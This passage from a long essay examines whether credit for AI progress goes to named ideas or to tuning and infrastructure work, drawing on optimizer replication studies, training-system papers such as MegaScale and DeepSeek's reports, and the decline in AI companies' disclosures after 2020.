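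Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 modifications, most of them newer, on models with 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. They scored the models on 12 tests of language and reasoning and trained the baseline three times to measure chance variation. If none of the 19 modifications worked, the usual 5% threshold would give a 62% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95^19), so they set a stricter one. Only two modifications passed, and one of them, HybridNorm, then broke down in training at 3 billion parameters on all three attempts.

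The title is slightly more negative than the results justify. Seven modifications that had looked neutral or mildly helpful in the smaller model finished training in the larger one, and all seven beat the larger baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky run could explain part of the gap, but the smaller baseline's scores had varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. Several of these modifications probably help by a small amount that the first test was too noisy to detect.

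### Optimizers that promised to double training speed

AdamW, a version of Adam, has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that a replacement trains them about twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) doubled AdamW's own speed on a small model by changing only the learning rate. The original learning rate came from a GPT-3 recipe that several of those papers had used for their baselines.

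They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they adjusted one setting at a time, kept any change that helped, and repeated this until no change improved the result. This search took too much compute for most runs on the largest model, so they extrapolated its settings from those of the smaller models.

To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at each model size,

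*L*(*D*) = α*D*^(−*B*) + β

where *D* is the amount of training data. From the curve they could read off how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If Muon reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needed 14 billion, Muon's speedup would be 1.4.

No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4-times speedup over AdamW. For the fastest ones, including Muon and Soap, the speedup fell to about 1.1 in the 1.2-billion-parameter model. At that size, AdamW and Muon did about equally well on ten standard tests, averaging 67.15 and 66.98. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

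Other researchers dispute that the speedup declines with model size. Qiu and colleagues maintained a speedup of about 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by using a formula to adjust the learning rate and weight decay to each model's width. With the wrong adjustment, the speedup quickly disappeared. Poor tuning can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one. However, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon's lead in loss shrinks as models grow if the ratio of data to parameters stays the same.

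In a follow-up, Wen, Dang and colleagues describe Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed instead of using weight decay, and report a speedup of 20–30%. The dispute isn't settled, but Moonshot has already trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, and Microsoft has used Muon for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### How well the diagnosis has held up

Later work on PPO, transformers and optimizers found similar problems, which supports Lipton and Steinhardt on the main point. The study by Melis and colleagues can't count as independent confirmation because it was their leading example. In 2025, Wen and colleagues still considered fair tuning the exception in optimizer research. Herel and Mikolov (2023), in *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, complained about people "inventing new names for the old tricks". They proposed that researchers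 publish their models' predictions so that others could check whether adding a new model to a group of existing ones improves the combined result.

Nobody has retested a random sample of papers, so it is unknown how common misattribution is. Researchers tend to retest claims that are famous or that they already doubt. Some named methods also do well in these experiments. SwiGLU kept its advantage in Google's test, Muon still beat a well-tuned AdamW, and Gundlach and colleagues attributed very large gains to some named ideas when they broke down a decade of progress.

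Lipton and Steinhardt also took seriously the objection that careful ablations can slow a field down. Their example was the 2012 AlexNet paper, which introduced several techniques without testing them separately, including some that later proved unnecessary. They conceded that the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it.

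### Does a name stand for the whole recipe?

Defenders of a method can reply that its name refers to everything needed to make it work. Someone who chooses PPO normally downloads code that includes the extra changes and gets the full benefit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, says that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". Researchers have catalogued 37 implementation details for PPO.

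Splitting up a recipe can also produce an unfair test. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a method called HyperConnections did badly at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. But the shared code supported only part of the method, and its inventors had reported success with the full version in a far larger model.

The reply is stronger when a method needs its own special details than when those details would help its rivals just as much. PPO's code changes also improved TRPO on every task, so they aren't a reason to prefer PPO. Xin's case is even clearer, because ordinary Muon could get nearly all of the benefit from better settings.

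Four of the five people who wrote the PPO paper are also listed as authors on the code in which Engstrom and colleagues found the nine changes, so it is mostly fair to credit them for PPO as a package. But a historian who explains PPO's success by clipping would be presenting about ten modest ideas as one clever one, and a forecaster could draw the wrong lesson from that.

### Tuning is not cluster infrastructure

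These experiments only partly support the first premise. They show that named methods got credit for gains that came from tuning and small pieces of code. None of the four main studies measured the benefit of keeping thousands of GPUs synchronized or recovering quickly from failures. A fair comparison keeps such factors the same for both methods, so it can't measure their effect.

Infrastructure affects the results when researchers compare methods by running time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison with equal data. With equal training time, it won on images but lost on language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image-generating models of up to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but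 AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. According to Wen and colleagues, good engineering can cut Muon's extra computation per step to under 10%, so whether Muon saves any time depends partly on how well it is implemented.

Hardware can affect which method looks best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov et al., 2025) ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's team apparently worked on one to eight GPUs, where small batches make sense, while Wen's used 128 of Google's chips, which need large batches to run efficiently. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) also reports that Muon handles larger batches better than AdamW does. In a 72-billion-parameter model, it reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches twice as large.

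The optimizer Sophia is the closest example in these studies of a method getting credit because of infrastructure. Its inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate for comparison, but their data loader didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models under half a billion parameters.

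To test infrastructure directly, an organization would train the same model on the same cluster with and without a particular system. Meta ran this kind of test when it compared NCCLX with Nvidia's standard library. Few organizations have a large enough cluster, and outsiders learn the result only if the owner publishes it.

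## Where systems work is recorded in papers, technical reports and contributor lists

The argument's second premise is that teams never publish much of their systems work in a citable form. Nobody outside the companies can measure what stays unpublished. But the published work can be traced from papers about training systems to long reports about models, where the same work is harder to credit.

### From systems papers to model reports

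In the 2010s, companies often devoted whole papers to training systems. Google described DistBelief, its software for training one network across many machines, at NeurIPS in 2012, and published a paper on its successor, TensorFlow, in 2015. As models outgrew single GPUs, other papers described ways to divide them across several. With Microsoft's ZeRO, each GPU stores only part of the optimizer's records instead of a full copy. GPipe and PipeDream give each GPU a block of consecutive layers and pass the data from one GPU to the next.

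The trouble with such a line is that the last GPU has nothing to do until the first results reach it. Engineers therefore cut each batch into pieces, so that one GPU can start on the second piece while the next GPU handles the first. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, proposed a schedule in which each GPU holds several small blocks of layers from different parts of the network. Idle time, as a share of working time, is then

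(*p* − 1) / (*vm*)

where *p* is the number of GPUs in the line, *m* is the number of pieces and *v* is the number of blocks on each GPU. With 16 GPUs and 32 pieces, the idle time is 47% of the working time if each GPU has one block and 23% if it has two. In practice the schedule made training over 10% faster. The team ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of their theoretical peak speed.

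Work like this was publishable, with a name, a formula and a measured gain, but the papers went to different audiences. GPipe appeared at NeurIPS and PipeDream at SOSP, an operating systems conference, although both addressed the same problem in the same year.

Once language models became the main focus, companies began to issue long technical reports named after the model, in which the training system was reduced to a section or left out. In *MegaScale*, ByteDance's Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) complained that such reports mostly compare model performance, "leaving out the specific details of the system infrastructure". Separate systems papers still appeared, including their own, which they presented at NSDI, a conference on networked systems. They thanked Deepak Narayanan, who had led the work on both PipeDream and the 2021 schedule, for guiding the paper through review.

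### Why teams leave work unpublished

Companies seldom explain why they don't publish something, though OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Two other likely reasons are that the work contains nothing new or suits only one company's hardware. These two are inferences from the kind of work involved, and any example has to come from work that someone eventually wrote up.

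MegaScale describes several fixes with little novelty, one of which shortened startup. Before training starts, the program on each GPU has to join the groups it will exchange results with. On 2,048 GPUs this took about 1,047 seconds with standard software, which was a nuisance whenever someone wanted to test a small change. The engineers found that the programs were queuing for a simple database that served one request at a time. Replacing it with Redis, a widely used alternative, cut the time to 361 seconds. They then reordered the steps so that the programs waited for each other less often, which cut it to below five seconds.

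Training also gradually slowed down. Jiang and colleagues traced this to pieces of code that ran at irregular moments on different machines, such as the routine that clears unused memory. One late machine made all the others wait. They changed or removed the code, and the slowdown stopped. A reviewer would struggle to find a publishable idea in these fixes, which appeared as a few paragraphs in a paper about a much larger system.

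Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes some work that suits one company's hardware. Meta's engineers adjusted the size of the chunks in which GPUs exchange data to match the delays on their network. They also split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams, which their switches could spread over different routes. Another company could borrow the approach but would have to find its own settings.

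This is probably the weakest of the three reasons, because work on particular hardware does get published. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), for example, describes training a language model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Engineers can usually find a general lesson in a local problem if their employer wants them to publish.

Companies can also be selective about what they keep secret. Jiang and colleagues described a training run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, but they didn't name the model and gave its size only as hundreds of billions of parameters. They also normalized the scale on their graph of its loss, which hides the actual values. ByteDance published the system but kept the model private, while many technical reports do the opposite. As a result, readers of the paper can't connect this infrastructure with a famous model.

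### The GPT-4 contributor list

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ends with an unusually detailed list of who worked on what. OpenAI names 18 core contributors to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ten of them have clearly infrastructure titles, such as supercomputing lead, throughput lead, and uptime and stability lead. Other headings cover compute cluster scaling, distributed training infrastructure and hardware correctness. For pretraining, OpenAI lists 24 people under "training run babysitting" and 15 under "optimization & architecture".

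Those numbers are a poor measure of effort, because many people appear under several headings. Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023), a blog analysis of the list, counted 815 entries shared among 284 people. Someone who helped for a week would get the same entry as someone who worked for a year. The list also leaves out people outside OpenAI. OpenAI thanks Microsoft, whose cloud division helped design and manage the infrastructure, in one sentence that names no individuals.

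Still, the list makes it hard to believe that OpenAI left out the infrastructure because it seemed unimportant. In the main text, OpenAI calls the development of infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably at different scales "a core component of this project". Its staff trained small models with the same methods and fitted a curve to their final loss,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

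where *C* is training compute, *a* and *b* describe how the loss falls as compute grows, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute they used. None of the small models had more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI published the curve and the prediction without describing the infrastructure that had made the small runs such a good guide to the large one.

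The contributor list in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gives individuals some credit. An engineer can point to it in a job application, and a historian can learn from it that the training run had to be monitored, but not what went wrong or how difficult it was to fix. OpenAI also asks readers to cite the whole work as "OpenAI (2023)", which treats ideas and infrastructure equally, since neither the person in charge of the network's architecture nor the supercomputing lead gets an individual citation.

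OpenAI used some of the same infrastructure headings in *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors*, its contributor list for the version of GPT-4 that reads images. For its later model o1, OpenAI grouped the reasoning researchers by standing, using labels such as "foundational contributors" and "core contributors", which give more information about people's importance to the project and less about the work they did.

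### What the Llama 3 report adds

Meta gave a much fuller account of its systems work on Llama 3. It trained the largest model on up to 16,384 GPUs in a cluster of about 24,000, with 240 petabytes of storage spread over 7,500 servers. Training used between 38% and 43% of the GPUs' peak speed. Their speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of the midday heat. When the GPUs all paused or restarted at once, the data center's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

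Besides the 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, Meta counted 47 planned interruptions for maintenance or changes to the settings or data. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected failures, GPU memory caused 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Staff had to intervene in a major way only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

Meta's table of causes attributes 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. GPU problems of all kinds therefore caused about 64% of the interruptions, not the 58.7% stated in the text. The error changes little, but outsiders can correct it only because Meta published the counts.

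Counts also let readers compare companies. The 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* collects failure figures from several projects, including the open models BLOOM and OPT. The last column below shows those figures divided by cluster size and time.

| Training run | GPUs | What the team reported | Per 1,000 GPUs per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 3–5 |
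| OPT | 992 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | Over 20 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.3 |
| MegaScale | Over 10,000 | Over 100 restarts in several weeks | Unknown |

The teams counted slightly different things, so only the largest difference deserves much weight. OPT seems to have had several times as many interruptions for its size as Llama 3, which suggests that Meta got much better at avoiding them between the two models or had better hardware. ByteDance's "several weeks" is too vague to compare.

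Other researchers have used Meta's figures. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through interruptions, cites the Llama 3 report for an average of 2.7 hours between failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), on running a cluster of 504 GPUs, cites it too. Citations of the infrastructure section all go to the model report, so a citation index doesn't distinguish them from citations by people who only tested Llama 3 on exam questions.

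Some of Meta's systems have papers of their own. The Llama 3 report refers readers to separate publications on the scheduler, the file system and the network. It covered NCCLX, Meta's communication library, in only a few paragraphs in 2024, and Si and colleagues published a full paper on it the following year. Other work has no separate paper. For example, Meta's engineers changed the pipeline schedule so that they could choose the number of pieces in a batch more freely, and the report describes the change without naming it.

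### What ByteDance and DeepSeek published

The MegaScale paper is unusually useful for judging contributions because Jiang and colleagues measured how much each part of the system added. On 12,288 GPUs, their system reached 55.2% utilization, compared with 41.2% for Megatron-LM, the open-source software they had built it on. At those speeds, training a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

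In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, utilization rose from 47.7% to 65.3% as improvements were added one after another. Three named methods from earlier papers accounted for 8.6 of the 17.6 percentage points gained. Two changed the network's design, and the third was LAMB, an optimizer that tolerates larger batches. Having the GPUs calculate while they exchanged data added 6.2 points, faster GPU code added 1.7, and miscellaneous fixes added 1.1.

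By this measure, named ideas and less famous engineering contributed about equally. But the last step, with LAMB, also tripled the batch size, and Megatron-LM by itself reached 53.0% with the larger batch. The faster GPU code also included a version of FlashAttention, which is a named idea. The measure covers only speed, so it leaves out what the system's ability to survive failures contributed, and without that ability a run of several weeks might not have finished.

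The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its work in several kinds of publication. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 details the model's architecture and algorithms. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper, explains how the hardware shaped the design. It appeared at ISCA, a computer architecture conference, and its 15 authors include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

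DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it contains many smaller networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different GPUs, the network between the GPUs limits how fast the model can write. Zhao's team worked out the limit for a case in which each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. At 50 gigabytes per second, the transfers take

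3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / (50 × 10⁹) ≈ 121 microseconds

The GPUs alternate between two groups of tokens, which doubles the time each layer takes. Over the model's 61 layers, that comes to 14.76 milliseconds per token, or at most about 67 tokens a second. With a much faster network from Nvidia, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Readers of such a paper can see why DeepSeek's engineers cared so much about moving less data, which they could not learn from a list of the model's named features.

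DeepSeek also released some of the software, publishing five collections of code over five days in February 2025, according to Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025). They included DeepEP, which handles communication between experts, DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices, and a file system called 3FS. DeepSeek described them in its *open infra index* (2025) as "humble building blocks" of its online service. Each one now has a name that other people can use, and DeepGEMM also has a reference to cite.

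The company gives yet more detail in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has a long section on infrastructure before it gets to pretraining. The engineers rewrote the expert layers so that the GPUs could calculate and communicate at once, which made them 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use. They also calculated how fast a network has to be. If a chip performs *C* operations per second and its network carries *B* bytes per second, calculation can hide the communication completely when

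*C*/*B* ≤ 6*hd*/3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144

Here *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and *d* is the width of each expert. Processing a token takes 6*hd* operations but only 3*h* bytes of communication for each expert it is sent to. Beyond that point, a faster network brings little benefit. DeepSeek addressed this advice to chip makers, which suggests that one motive for publishing systems work is to tell hardware suppliers what a buyer needs.

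The same report shows how much infrastructure work a named idea can require. DeepSeek used the optimizer Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4. Muon needs a whole matrix of parameters at once, but ZeRO normally splits matrices across GPUs. The engineers had to devise a way to assign whole matrices to GPUs so that each had a similar load, which usually took less than 10% extra memory. Someone summarizing DeepSeek-V4 would probably mention Muon and leave out the matrix assignment.

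DeepSeek sometimes expands part of a report into a separate paper. The DeepSeek-V4 report has one subsection on the sandboxes in which AI agents practice tasks during training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a later paper devoted to this system, with more than 80 authors. It gives engineers on that team a publication, though perhaps not much individual credit.

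An even more complete record comes from outside the big commercial laboratories. With *K2-Horizon* (2026), the LLM360 project released six language models with their training data, training logs, code and intermediate versions. It also released xLLM, the system on which it trained them. Logs can preserve small repairs that nobody would put in a paper, but a historian would have to read them, and they are still awkward to cite.

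### Do machine learning papers cite systems papers?

This gives some support to an objection to the second premise. The systems work may be public, and people who write about machine learning may simply not read the proceedings of NSDI, SOSP or ISCA. If so, the published record is less skewed than the part of it they read.

Machine learning researchers do cite some of this literature. *Pangu Ultra*, a model report, cites MegaScale and PipeDream. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a paper on how model performance changes with scale, cites MegaScale and Megatron-LM. Shoeybi and colleagues cited GPipe and PipeDream when they introduced Megatron-LM in 2019. But all three teams were concerned with large-scale training themselves. Researchers who test new methods on a few GPUs have little reason to cite a paper about training on 10,000, and they write a large share of the field's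 papers.

Systems researchers cite model reports too. Besides *TrainMover*'s use of Llama 3, *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) cites the report on Seed1.5-VL, a ByteDance model that reads images and text. *MegaScale-Omni* describes a system for training models that handle several kinds of media. Citations therefore run in both directions between the two literatures, but a handful of papers is too few to tell how often.

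The choice of conference may still have some effect on which work gets cited. In its paragraph on splitting a model across a line of GPUs, Meta's Llama 3 report cites GPipe, the version of this method published at a machine learning conference, but not PipeDream, the version published at a systems conference. The report also cites Narayanan's 2021 paper, so this one omission may mean very little.

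In the first paragraph of the GPT-4 report's introduction, OpenAI cites 34 works as examples of recent interest and progress in language models. They include FlashAttention, Rabe and Staats's paper on attention, and a paper on specialized GPU code, but not GPipe, PipeDream, ZeRO or Megatron-LM, even though OpenAI had entire teams working on distributed training. Someone who started from the most famous model of 2023 and looked up those works would find software that makes a single GPU faster, but none of the four best-known systems for making thousands of GPUs work together.

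## What AI companies stopped disclosing after 2020

The argument's third premise is that companies have disclosed less about how they train their models since 2020. The leading American companies have clearly disclosed less about network designs, model sizes and data. The change is less clear for infrastructure, because OpenAI said little about its clusters even in 2020.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

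Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and described it in detail. They gave the number of layers, the width of each layer, the batch size and the learning rate for eight versions of the model. They also listed the five collections of text used for training and each one's share of the training mix, from 60% for filtered web pages to 3% for Wikipedia. They reported that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining the model to fix it would have cost too much.

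In an appendix, they calculated the training compute as

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

Processing each token during training takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters brings the total to six. Anyone who knows the size of an ordinary transformer and the amount of text it was trained on can therefore calculate its training compute. A company that wants to hide its training compute has to withhold at least one of those two numbers.

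Brown and colleagues wrote much less about hardware. They used V100 GPUs on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, but didn't say how many or what utilization they achieved. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training, estimated that the work took about 310 GPUs running for 90 days. That estimate assumes the fastest type of V100, working at its full theoretical speed. At 40% utilization, roughly what Meta later achieved with Llama 3, training would have needed two and a half times as many GPUs.

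Google was more open about infrastructure in 2022. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* announced a model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 6,144 of Google's own TPU chips at 57.8% of their peak speed. Google attributed this efficiency to a redesigned transformer block and to the way it divided the work. According to *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, Google used two groups of 3,072 chips and split each layer across up to 12 chips, with 256 such sets in each group working on different data. It didn't arrange the chips in a pipeline, which would have left some of them idle at times. The review also reports that Google shared nothing about the infrastructure behind PaLM's successor, PaLM 2.

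OpenAI withheld even more about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the model as a "Transformer-style model" trained on public and licensed data, and gives no further details of its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. The report includes a graph of loss against compute, but the graph shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1.

The most capable models are now the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration of several of their top systems. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article.

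The table below compares these disclosures. PaLM's compute and data figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The last column describes several leading models together, based mostly on the AI Index. A dash means the index has no information on that item.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Leading US models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, widths and attention pattern | Described, including a redesigned block | "Transformer-style" | – |
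| Parameters | 175 billion | 540 billion | Withheld | Withheld for several |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Withheld | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models |
| Data | Five sources, 300 billion tokens | 780 billion tokens | Public and licensed, no amounts | Size withheld for several |
| Hardware | V100 GPUs, number not given | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | Withheld | – |
| Utilization | Not given | 57.8% | Withheld | – |

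In this small sample, companies disclosed the most about hardware and utilization in 2022, not 2020. Other developers' disclosures were also inconsistent in that period. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists 4,096 chips for Google's Gopher model but no chip count for GPT-3 or Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

Smaller developers still publish such details. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports up to 512 GPUs, an average utilization of about 21% and a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Its developers had a legal reason to calculate the total, because the European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) breaks down about 53,000 GPU-hours by training stage, but it excludes tests, discarded runs and retries, which involve a lot of infrastructure work. EngGPT2 used less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute, so its figures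 are a poor guide to how a leading company runs a cluster in 2026.

### Why companies and their staff say they publish less

OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. It said it planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more, since withholding the same details serves both.

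In some cases, competition alone seems to have been enough to make companies disclose less. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing. Anthropic told Albergotti that it still published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Albergotti wrote that the chief executive of another major AI company "looked at me like I was crazy" when asked about plans to publish its discoveries.

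Google DeepMind, which had built its reputation on published breakthroughs, also tightened its publication rules. The *Financial Times* first reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the new rules made it harder to publish studies, especially ones that might draw attention to flaws in Google's products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it still supported publication and was changing its policies so its teams could keep contributing to wider research.

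A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and then Google suddenly wanted them to build products. Zeki, a data company that tracks where AI staff move, thinks the publication rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to researchers. But the five current and former staff who explained the departures to Nolan cited rivals' pay and stock, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

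A six-month delay will matter little to someone writing a history ten years later, though a researcher can lose credit if somebody else publishes first. The tougher review is more serious for the historical record because it can stop a paper from being published at all.

AI companies also rarely benefit from publishing, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed points out, whereas drug companies can protect published findings with patents. Google's 2017 transformer paper has become a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it, according to the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla. Both comments appear in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on how seldom AI startups publish.

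### Attempts to measure the decline

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models. It covers 15 areas, including data acquisition, model access and monitoring after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

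The two averages, 58 and 40, aren't strictly comparable because the researchers revised their criteria for the 2025 edition and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half. An average of 40 across 13 companies makes a total of 520 points. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and if Alibaba and DeepSeek had done no better, the other nine companies would average about 52. The newcomers could therefore account for up to about 12 of the 18 points lost. The other six could reflect greater secrecy, but also the new criteria or other changes in the list of companies.

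The results for individual companies are more convincing. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Of the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. Harder criteria could lower everyone's score, but they wouldn't by themselves reverse the ranking. Some changes in behavior are also easy to verify. For example, Meta didn't release a technical report for Llama 4. IBM scored 95 under the new criteria, so a company could still do well.

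The index is a poor guide to how much each company discloses about infrastructure, because it also counts disclosures about energy use, risks and effects on society. It did show that the whole industry disclosed little about training data and compute. But DeepSeek ranked in the bottom half even though it had published some of the most detailed accounts of training systems of any company.

Secrecy can also distort the statistics people use to follow the field. The AI Index shows reported parameter counts staying near one trillion for three years, but the leading companies had stopped reporting their models' sizes, so the graph doesn't show whether the largest models were still growing. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, kept rising.

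Another approach is to count papers. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, who studies how science works, and his team posted a preprint, described by 许, on how much research AI startups publish. It covered all 317 AI companies that were "unicorns", meaning private firms worth more than $1 billion, at some point between 1998 and 2025. The team found 2,077 journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Of these, 1,389 had passed peer review.

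More than half of the AI startups Ioannidis examined had no qualifying publications. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more qualifying publications. Together, the startups produced about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. Ioannidis finds it paradoxical that companies said to be transforming science publish so little in the scientific literature for others to check.

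These numbers show that AI startups publish little, but not that they publish less than they used to. The count leaves out blog posts and most technical reports, where many companies now announce their work. It also excludes Google and Meta, which are not startups. And many unicorns presumably build products on other companies' models, so they may have no training methods to hide. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told 许 that the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether others get enough code, data or model weights to verify the work and build on it.

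Growing secrecy might not show up in the number of papers a company publishes. Daniel Zhang of Stanford, who helped set up the transparency index, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many AI papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

### Does secrecy hide ideas or infrastructure?

Secrecy arguably hides infrastructure work more than ideas. An idea such as PPO's clipping can be explained in a sentence, so researchers can easily take it to a new employer, and they change jobs often. By Zeki's count, 25% of the research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models, joined OpenAI in June.

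Know-how about running a cluster is harder to take to a new employer than an idea is. It depends on the old employer's software and on settings that suit particular hardware. It is also spread across many people, so an engineer who leaves takes only part of it.

An idea that spreads through hiring can reach competitors without entering the published record, so every leading company might use a method that no historian can cite. If a university researcher later reinvents the method and names it, that person will probably get the credit. Some infrastructure work is also easy for employees to take to a new company. Zeki's figures include engineers as well as researchers, and some fixes are very easy to describe, such as ByteDance's replacement of a slow database with Redis.

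Companies also withhold ideas. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and training method along with its hardware, Anthropic withheld findings about capabilities, and DeepMind's rules restricted papers on valuable techniques. The GPT-4 report mainly omitted the architecture, size, compute and data, all of which the GPT-3 paper had included. Neither document gave the number of GPUs or their utilization.

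Some infrastructure work has stayed public. Meta issued no technical report on Llama 4, but Si and colleagues published a paper on NCCLX, the company's communication library. One possible reason is that a competitor can try a new training method almost immediately, whereas software for 100,000 GPUs is useful only to the few companies that have that many.

Secrecy since 2023 has therefore probably kept recent ideas out of the record as well as infrastructure work, and nobody outside the companies can say which loss is larger. This complicates the argument about forecasts. The first two premises imply that readers learn too much about ideas and too little about engineering, so they should overestimate the importance of breakthroughs. But outsiders can estimate how much compute a company used even when they can't see its new algorithms. Recent progress may therefore look to them more like pure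 scaling than it was, which would lead them to underestimate the importance of breakthroughs in their forecasts.

### The loss curves of late 2026

OpenAI, which in 2023 had cited safety as a reason to withhold information, partly reversed course on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the numbers would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

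Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, which is also called log-perplexity. The model reads a text it has not trained on and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

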